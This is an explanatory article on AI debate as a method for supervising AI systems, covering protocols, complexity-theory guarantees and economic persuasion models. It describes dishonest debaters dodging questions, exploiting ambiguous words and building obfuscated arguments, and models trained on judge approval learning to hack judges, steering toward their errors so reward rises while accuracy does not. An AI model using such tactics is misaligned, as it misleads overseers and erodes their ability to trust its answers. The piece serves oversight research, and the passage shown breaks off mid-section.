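# When debate between AI systems finds the truth and when it rewards persuasion

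## How AI debate works and what counts as success

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other attacks it. The judge may be a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters. The verdict is used as the answer to the question or as a reward in training, which makes the systems more likely to repeat whatever won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Debate can work only if it is easier to win by arguing for a true position than for a false one. This depends on the judge, the debaters' incentives and the rules of the exchange, which researchers call the protocol.

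Developers need such a method because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the better-rated ones more common. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

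*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify even one. A second system that looks for flaws could point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly decide whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract. But the objection may be wrong in a way the lawyer cannot see, so it has to be checked too, and so may the reply to it. In a debate, two AI systems keep challenging each other's arguments until they reach a point that the judge, here the lawyer, can settle.

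### From question to reward

The 2018 version of the game is zero-sum. Both systems receive the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, so the judge now favours Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that would change the judge's mind again, she concedes and Bob wins. The judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska, because each debater picks only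 the point most likely to decide the matter. A debater who switches to a new answer partway through, such as Hawaii, loses. In an idealised version of the game, a judge with limited computing power can settle a very large class of problems (PSPACE, in complexity theory) by following one such line of argument.

Training requires turning the verdict into a number. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge vote on each transcript eight times and averaged the votes. If Alice wins six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce statements that received higher scores. Usually copies of one model argue both sides (self-play), which keeps the opponents close in strength.

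A poor opening answer tends to lose against a competent opponent, so the hope is that training will improve the opening answers. Once it has, the user can skip the debate and take the first answer to a question.

Debate can be used to answer a single question or to train a model, and the two uses need different things from the judge. Someone who wants an answer needs the verdict on that question to be right. A developer training a model can tolerate many wrong verdicts, as long as verdicts overall do not favour false answers and this remains true as the debaters get better at winning. Most experiments use models that have not been trained to debate, and treat the judge's accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the training signal. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) state in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this is a proxy, since the theoretical guarantees cover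 only debaters whose training has converged.

### What debate has to beat

The simplest comparison is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the possible answers and gets no help. Debate is useful only if the judge does better with it than this. Many experiments use information asymmetry, in which the debaters can read a source text, such as a short story, but the judge sees only what they quote from it. The judge's accuracy when answering directly without the text then serves as a floor for debate, and its accuracy with the full text serves as a rough ceiling.

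A judge's score after a debate needs to be compared with a baseline, because the judge may already have known the answer. For example, a judge who scores 85% after a debate may have scored 84% before it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the judge's belief before the debate as the baseline and counts only the change from it as an effect of debating.

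In consultancy, a single AI system argues without an opponent for an answer the experimenter has assigned, and the judge may ask it questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this condition as a worst case of RLHF, in which the system is actively dishonest whenever its assigned answer is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, with one model arguing for one answer and a less informed person deciding whether to accept it.

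The coin toss makes consultancy easy to beat, though, because a judge who always trusts the consultant scores exactly 50%, and real assistants are not wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it chose itself. If it is right 90% of the time, a judge who always trusts it also scores 90%, without checking anything. Accuracy figures from the two forms of consultancy are therefore not directly comparable, and evaluators of the open form have to look separately at the cases where the consultant chose wrongly.

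Many debate experiments assign each debater an answer to defend, unlike the 2018 design, which doesn't require anyone to defend a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer-critic debate, in which one system produces a solution and a second assesses it, and may agree with it. Comparing this format with open consultancy isolates the critic's contribution.

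### Measures of success

The most common measure of success is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth. Computing it requires questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

When a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are right, so a user can discard the doubtful verdicts and rely on the rest. To get honest probabilities, Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Exaggerating confidence lowers a judge's expected score. Ignoring the penalty, a judge who is really 70% sure can expect a score of about −0.88 by reporting 70%, and about −1.35 by reporting 95%. Other studies use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Both scores also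 reward confidence in correct answers, so neither measures calibration alone.

When debate is used as a training method, the accuracy of the proposed answer matters most, because users will receive that answer. It can change independently of the judge's accuracy. Training may improve the answers while the judge gets worse at telling good ones from bad, or the judge may stay as accurate as before without the answers improving.

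A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and the judge accepts them all. The judge is 80% accurate, but its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore score the judge separately on right and wrong answers and average the two scores. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

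Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances more harmful in training than false rejections, because they reward the model for flawed reasoning, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. This is right for a system that answers alone. It is less clear when a critic is trained to win, because every false rejection also rewards the critic for a bad objection, and the critic will make more of them.

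### How a debater can win more while its answers get worse

Training raises whatever the reward measures, which here is the judge's approval. The judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out, but systematic ones don't, and a model can learn to produce exactly the answers that trigger them, a behavior called judge hacking.

A hypothetical example shows how training can raise a model's reward while making it less accurate. A judge who hears no debate accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of ordinary wrong answers, and 95% of wrong answers that come with a long, confident derivation. A model that is right 60% of the time and makes only ordinary errors gets an average reward of 0.66. During training, the model learns to produce the confident derivations. It is now right only 50% of the time, and all its errors are of the persuasive kind. Its average reward has risen to about 0.93, so anyone watching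 only the reward would conclude that training was going well.

Real training runs show the same pattern. In Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained on a judge's verdicts without an opposing critic. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at 0.20.

Adding an opponent is supposed to make right answers more rewarding than persuasive wrong ones. If the opponent can show the judge the error in a confident derivation, and the judge then accepts such answers 40% of the time instead of 95%, a model can again earn more by giving right answers. But the opponent might also talk the judge out of right answers, and then the incentive depends on which kind of answer suffers more. We can't tell which from win rates when a model plays against itself, because the two sides' rewards always sum to one and the model's average stays at one half however good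 or bad its answers become.

### Truth advantage and the skill gap

Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A simple model, which is an illustration and not a fit to any data, gives this claim a size:

P(true side wins) = logistic(t + s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ is the honest debater's skill and s₂ is the dishonest debater's. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. The term t is the truth advantage, which measures how far the judge leans towards the correct side when both sides argue equally well. Its unit is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. If the true side wins 60% of debates between equally skilled debaters, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and t is about 0.41. If the dishonest debater's skill then exceeds the honest debater's by 0.41, each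 side has a 50% chance of winning.

Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, make the truth advantage easier to picture. A player with rating R₁ beats one with rating R₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*). One unit of log-odds equals about 174 points, so a truth advantage of 0.41 is worth about 70.

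| True side's win rate at equal skill | Truth advantage t | Liar's Elo lead that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |

If arguing for the truth adds t = 0.41 to a debater's log-odds of winning, but the lying debater is rated 200 Elo points higher, the truthful debater wins only 32% of the time. This is why the 2018 proposal calls for debaters of matched strength, and why self-play is attractive.

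Experimenters can estimate the truth advantage, t. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave each debater one Elo rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. The first rating minus the second is the debater's t in Elo points. They found that t grew as debaters became more persuasive, whereas t is fixed in the illustrative model.

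Average judge accuracy before training also doesn't determine how often debaters will answer correctly after it. Suppose debaters are equally skilled, can choose their answers, and learn which answers win. If the true side wins 60% of the time on every question, the true answer is always more likely to win, and training should push debaters towards answering every question correctly. Now suppose the true side wins 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half. Average judge accuracy is still 60%, but the false answer is more likely to win on the second half, so a well-trained debater will give it there and be right on only half of all the questions.

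### Why courts are relevant

Irving and colleagues see legal argument as a useful analogy for AI debate because experts in court explain details to judges and jurors who lack their knowledge. In an adversarial procedure, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a judge or jury decides between them, while in an inquisitorial procedure, the judge or a neutral investigator gathers the evidence. Courts have long had to choose between the two, so evidence from law bears on whether a decision-maker learns more from two interested parties than from an inquiry without them.

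Courts are an imperfect analogy for AI debate. A lawyer must argue for the client, just as debaters in the AI experiments with assigned answers must defend the answers they are given, but a debater in the original proposal may choose to defend the true answer. Litigants also differ in how much they can spend on lawyers, so courts provide evidence about contests between unequal opponents, an inequality that self-play is designed to avoid.

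## What complexity theory proves about debate

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. It has produced the strongest guarantees for debate, though only for idealised debaters and judges. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, which reads the question and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

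They prove that for every problem in a class called PSPACE, one can choose such a judge so that optimal play leads to the right answer in a polynomial number of moves. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, which may be very long because n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ different states. Finding the winner of a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play is in PSPACE. So is simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of its state stays small.

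### How taking turns narrows a question

A judge working alone can solve only the problems in P, those with a polynomial-time method. If an AI system proposes a solution x, the judge only has to check it, so the judge can also handle problems in NP. A sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to solve. The answer to question q is yes if some x makes the judge's check H(q, x) output true, written ∃x H(q, x).

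If an opponent can attack the solution with a reply y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some solution x survives every reply y. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of moves can grow with the length of the question, a textbook theorem shows that these alternating conditions can express every problem in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small version of their game, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. In each round, Alice has to split her count between two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he says is wrong.

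| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge checks Alice's additions and then checks whether one number, 15, is prime. It equals 3 × 5, so Bob wins. A false total cannot be the sum of two true parts, so Bob always has a false half to attack. If Alice had given the correct total, six, and split it honestly, Bob would have had no false half to attack. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds and ends with one primality test.

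A debate about a long computation works the same way. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step that the judge can carry out.

The theorem assumes that debaters play optimally, which trained ones may not do, and it puts no limit on their computing power. Bob could choose correctly in each round only because he knew the true counts. For numbers 1,000 bits long, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could perform.

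Finally, the judge has to be right about the last step. In the theorem the judge is always right, because the "right answer" is defined as whatever follows from H's verdicts when both sides play perfectly. If H thought that 15 was prime, seven would be the winning answer. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

### Cross-examination

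Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tried the game with people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 and described the results in *Writeup* (2020). Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who did not, and one of them defended a wrong answer. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

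Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, as in the prime-counting game, but dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words.

Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three between 1 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged on the first count, he lists 2, 3 and 5, and if challenged on the second, he lists 5 and 7. Each defence works on its own, but together they count 5 twice.

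The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made a claim, before the debate turned to any part of that claim. The copy has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 without knowing which answer will help the opponent later. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the way the two counts add up, and if it says no, the debater attacks the second count. If copies contradict each other, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge.

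With a language model, the experimenter only has to remove the later messages and run the model again. Human debaters had to approximate this, for example by replaying the debate from an earlier round whenever an answer surprised the opponent.

For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. In the basic game, each state of a computation has to be short enough to describe to the judge. With cross-examination, a debater can commit to a state far too large to write down, because the opponent can ask copies of the debater about any single bit of it, and the copies have to answer consistently. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination also seemed to help in practice.

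### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination makes a liar commit to an argument, but the honest debater still has to find the flaw in it. The next problem Barnes and colleagues named was arguments too "big" for either debater to understand. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate with reasonable effort.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cryptography. Let N be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime, but no one knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into two intervals and says that neither contains a factor.

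Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring N. If he guesses, he has a 50% chance of picking the false claim in each round, and a less than one in a million chance of picking it 20 rounds in a row. The PSPACE theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor N.

Obfuscation doesn't need cryptography. To defend a false statement F, a liar can take any statement B that both debaters think is 50% likely and make two claims:

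1. If B is true, then F is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, then F is true.

Together the two claims imply F. If B is true, only claim 1 is false, and if B is false, only claim 2 is false. Neither debater knows which claim is false. The liar can split each claim again in the same way with new statements, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments.

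The judge can't solve the problem by siding with a debater who says "there is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it", because a dishonest debater could then defeat a long true argument by saying the same thing. But if the judge rejects the objection, obfuscated arguments win.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making one debater, Alice, write out her whole argument. The other debater, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a mistake by going through the steps himself, which takes about as much computing power as producing the argument did.

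"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" models human judgement as a black box that can be questioned but not inspected. It proves that a judge can verify any polynomial-time computation that uses such judgements while making only a constant number of them, however long the computation is. The honest debater needs only slightly more time than the computation takes and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Both debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately, since they cannot ask a person about every step.

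People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because its method is flawed. She has to state how likely a human rater is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes this figure, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if about 75% of them agree that the study is flawed.

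This version works only if small changes in human answers have small effects on the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a computation K-Lipschitz if changing every answer probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², and for some computations K is as large as the number of steps.

The number of samples may be constant, but it is large. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The theorem describes how the sampling requirement scales and isn't a guide to budgeting. The researchers also proved the theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

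The main drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. A programmer, for example, would have to document every part of a program in enough detail to answer any possible objection. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of an argument that a person could check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version the system itself relies on is short.

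### How much of a debate the judge has to read

If Alice writes out everything, the transcript may be very long, but the judge can skip nearly all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to decide correctly.

The method applies to any calculation that a circuit of simple logic gates can perform, where each gate has two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the list or gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, then the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates.

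Alice can even carry out the judge's work in this way, with Bob checking it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for an input of length n, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information that depends only on n. The judge can't manage with many fewer bits, because any problem whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires at least log₂ n.

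These figures count bits but don't measure how hard they are to judge. Anyone can check a logic gate, but a lawyer may need an hour to judge one sentence of a contract. The debaters in this model also have unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments don't arise.

### Prover-estimator debate

When an argument is too long to write out, the debaters have to break it into parts and explore only some of them. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first released in 2025, does this without requiring Bob, the estimator, to find the flaw in an argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They debate that sub-claim in the same way, and repeat the process until they reach one that the judge can decide.

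In the factoring example, suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, so he gives each a 90% probability. He can still give her overall claim a probability of zero, because he also states the probabilities of combinations of sub-claims.

Suppose the judge could check an interval directly, and Alice picks one and says that Bob's 90% probability for the claim about it is too low. She gains 0.1, the amount by which Bob was wrong, if the claim is true, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Unless she knows more than Bob about where the factor lies, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero.

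In earlier rounds, which have no verdict, the protocol compares the probability Bob gave a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. If Bob changes his position, Alice can gain from the inconsistency. The stakes rise in every round, so an honest Alice gains more when she catches him than she lost before.

The theorem guarantees Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable. Here d is the depth of the breakdown and ρ measures stability, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. The theorem also shows that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to roughly her accuracy multiplied by 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Against him, an Alice who is right on 80% of questions earns at most about 80% of what she could earn by always being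 right.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. For a correct proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, ρ is 100. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He then gives the true conclusion a probability of zero, although he is off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any of them.

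Now suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, Bob has to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice can exploit errors that large, and ρ is only 4.

Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat false claims, but true claims may also lose. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence and works poorly for mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical sub-claims by computer and debating the rest.

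The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used the probability of a sub-claim given others, while the corrected definition uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

There are also obstacles to using the protocol in training. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round, and this factor is about a billion at q = 10. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that nobody can run because it needs the true answers, so training would have to find him another way. He also depends on Alice's strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

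### The instance-optimal protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probability estimates with random checks. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

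Suppose a claim is true only if a majority of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is lying about the majority, at most 49 support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error, even if he has no idea which ones she is wrong about. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false answer may change the result, and Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive to individual errors.

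The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from an older branch of complexity theory and equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Over d levels, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions are enough to catch a false answer with 99% probability. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking every end point would take about 9.5 billion checks.

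In this protocol, playing honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. If the best way of breaking down a question has sensitivity ρ at every step, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ judgements, including Bob's predictions of what the judge would say. When all q sub-claims are necessary at every step, ρ equals q, and Bob and the judge must in effect search the entire tree. The obfuscation problem therefore has no efficient solution for such arguments within the model.

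The black box is also why debate uses a second debater. If the judge's reasoning were a fully specified computation, a single untrusted AI system could prove any answer in PSPACE to a polynomial-time judge, by the 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE. That theorem fails when the computation relies on a black box.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. It shows that one system is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgements in it change. The judge can then spot-check the computation, and in the paper's most efficient protocol the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε.

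Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, though the two frameworks differ in other ways. Debate may therefore work in these theorems more because the evidence is redundant than because there is an opponent.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Random errors are fairly easy to deal with. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is wrong less than 1% of the time.

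How much repetition a protocol needs depends on its rules. In the prime-counting game, only the final test and a few additions can go wrong. A judge who reads 23 bits and misreads each with 1% probability makes at least one mistake in about 21% of debates. Doubly-efficient debate allows for random variation in the judge's answers, but only when K is small, because small errors at many steps can otherwise change the result. Prover-estimator debate assumes that the judge gives a fixed answer to each question, so a developer would first have to combine several raters' answers.

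The instance-optimal protocol is more fragile because it relies on thousands of repetitions, and Alice fails if she loses even one. If the judge wrongly rejects one true sub-claim in 1,000, an honest Alice has a 99% chance of losing at least once in 4,700 runs. The judge would have to re-examine each apparent lie before ruling against her.

Repetition doesn't help against systematic errors. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to 100, and the judge classifies every number correctly except 91, which the judge believes is prime although it is 7 × 13. If Alice gives the correct answer, 25, Bob objects in each round to whichever half contains 91 until only 91 is left, and the judge rules against her. If she says 26, she wins. The judge is right about 99% of the numbers, but the one mistake decides every debate about this question because the debaters lead the judge to it.

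The same thing happens in the other protocols. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can point to a correct step that the judge wrongly thinks is a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their 2023 results extend to a judge who is wrong about some set of questions. The debate query theorem assumes that the judge checks the chosen gate correctly.

In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and d = 5, a correct opening answer is worth about 1/4,096, while a mistaken verdict in the last round can be worth up to 1. If Alice finds questions that the judge gets wrong, she can therefore earn far more by exploiting them than by answering correctly. Bob can protect himself by predicting the judge's mistakes, but then both debaters are learning what the judge believes, whether or not it is true.

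Low sensitivity offers some protection, because a few wrong judgements cannot overturn a conclusion that rests on many. It doesn't protect against a mistake that the evidence shares. If 66 papers use the same faulty data and the judge never notices the fault, checking more of them won't reveal it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. The paper's online version adds that debate lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence. Human judges have biases that can lead to systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues discuss in *Confirmation Bias*.

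*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a rule for judges who are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on up to that fraction of all possible questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only with an argument that survives any such changes. In the prime-counting example with ε = 1%, Bob can change the judge's verdict on one number. This is enough to defeat any exact count, even the correct one, but not the claim that there are fewer than 30 primes up to 100.

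A list of marked questions would be too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up, which is a form of cross-examination. The rule may still fail because of how one measures ε. A judge who is wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask may be wrong on most of the questions that trained debaters bring up, since debaters can learn to steer towards that 1%. Developers can record the questions debaters bring up, but they need to know the true answers to find out how often the judge is wrong.

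## Economic models of judges who rely on interested parties

In the 1980s economists began to ask what a decision-maker can learn from people with a stake in the decision. Many of their models are persuasion games, which *What the Seller Won’t Tell You* (2008) defines as games in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence the buyers' actions. A party in such a game can withhold facts but cannot invent them.

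### Withholding evidence

Milgrom and Roberts published the basic results in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Suppose a drug company has run ten trials and holds a certified record of each. The regulator knows there were ten trials but not how they turned out. If the company hands over six records of success, a sceptical regulator assumes the other four trials failed, because the company would have handed over any other successes too. The company gains nothing by hiding failures and loses by hiding a success, so the regulator learns how many trials succeeded.

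Full disclosure can also emerge when the regulator starts out less suspicious. Suppose companies must disclose all their records or none, every count of successes from zero to ten is equally likely, and the regulator at first assumes that a silent company has an average drug, with five successes. Companies with six or more successes will then disclose. The regulator can now infer that silent companies have between zero and five successes, an average of 2.5, so companies with three or more disclose as well. This continues until only companies with no successes have nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.

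Real decision-makers may be less sceptical than this, as laboratory tests of disclosure can show, but an opponent can make up for a judge's naivety. Suppose a patients' group that wants the drug rejected has the same ten records. The company shows the six successes and the group shows the four failures. Even a regulator who just counts the records shown, without asking what is missing, will find that the drug succeeded in six cases out of ten.

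The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* summarises the conditions for this result. The parties must be equally well informed, both must have verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them must prefer the decision that full information would lead to. A zero-sum debate with two possible verdicts meets the last condition, because one side always prefers the right verdict. A second company that also wanted the drug approved would not help, because it would hide the same four failures.

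Both results fail if the parties can lie. If the company could forge records, it would show ten successes however the trials had gone, and the regulator would learn nothing from the count. An AI debater can write a false sentence as easily as a true one. When debaters quote from a source text, software can check that the quotations are exact, which makes them hard evidence in the economists' sense. But debaters can still lie about what the quotations mean. Obfuscated arguments violate another condition, because the honest debater has no evidence showing where the flaw is.

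### The burden of proof

The regulator in this example knows how many trials took place, but judges often don't know whether any evidence exists, so they can't tell whether a silent party is hiding evidence or has none. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two such parties with one who investigates alone. He proves that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

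In a simplified example, Ann and Ben dispute a boundary, and each is equally likely to be right. Ann has a 90% chance of finding a document that settles the matter, and Ben has a 10% chance. A neutral surveyor has a 50% chance, the average of the two. He has to guess when he finds nothing, so he is wrong in 25% of all cases.

Suppose a judge hears both Ann and Ben, each of whom will show the document only if it helps their own case. The judge puts the burden of proof on Ann, so Ben wins if neither shows anything. The judge is wrong only when Ann is right but has found nothing, which happens in 5% of cases. If the judge put the burden on Ben instead, the error rate would be 45%. To benefit from the parties' silence, the judge has to know which of them is more likely to have evidence.

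In the 1996 working paper, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns to a party's information, which the arbitrator's own investigation lacks. If Ann and Ben each had a 50% chance of finding the document, the judge would be wrong in 25% of cases, the same as the surveyor. Concentrating the same total ability in one party lowers the error rate to 5%. Copies of one AI model are usually about equally well informed, so in this simplified setting a judge gains nothing from choosing which copy bears the burden of proof.

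However, the burden of proof can itself make one party better informed, because it affects how hard each party searches for evidence. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a lawsuit in which both sides pay to search. In the paper's numerical example, the plaintiff is right half the time. There is always one piece of evidence, which points to the right side in 70% of cases, and half the time there is also a second piece that is decisive. A successful search finds all the evidence. The parties may withhold evidence but not forge it.

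If neither party submits anything, the court rules for the defendant. The plaintiff can win only by producing evidence, so he searches hard enough to find it 86% of the time. The defendant needs evidence only to answer the plaintiff's, so he searches less and finds it 50% of the time. This difference justifies the court's rule, because submitting nothing is stronger evidence against the party that searched harder.

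### When cross-examination makes decisions worse

Fluet and Lanzi then add cross-examination. Suppose the plaintiff has submitted only the weaker piece of evidence and the defendant has no evidence to counter it. The defendant's lawyer can question the plaintiff, hoping to convince the court that the plaintiff is hiding the decisive piece. The questioning is an imperfect test because a truthful plaintiff may fail it and a deceitful one may pass.

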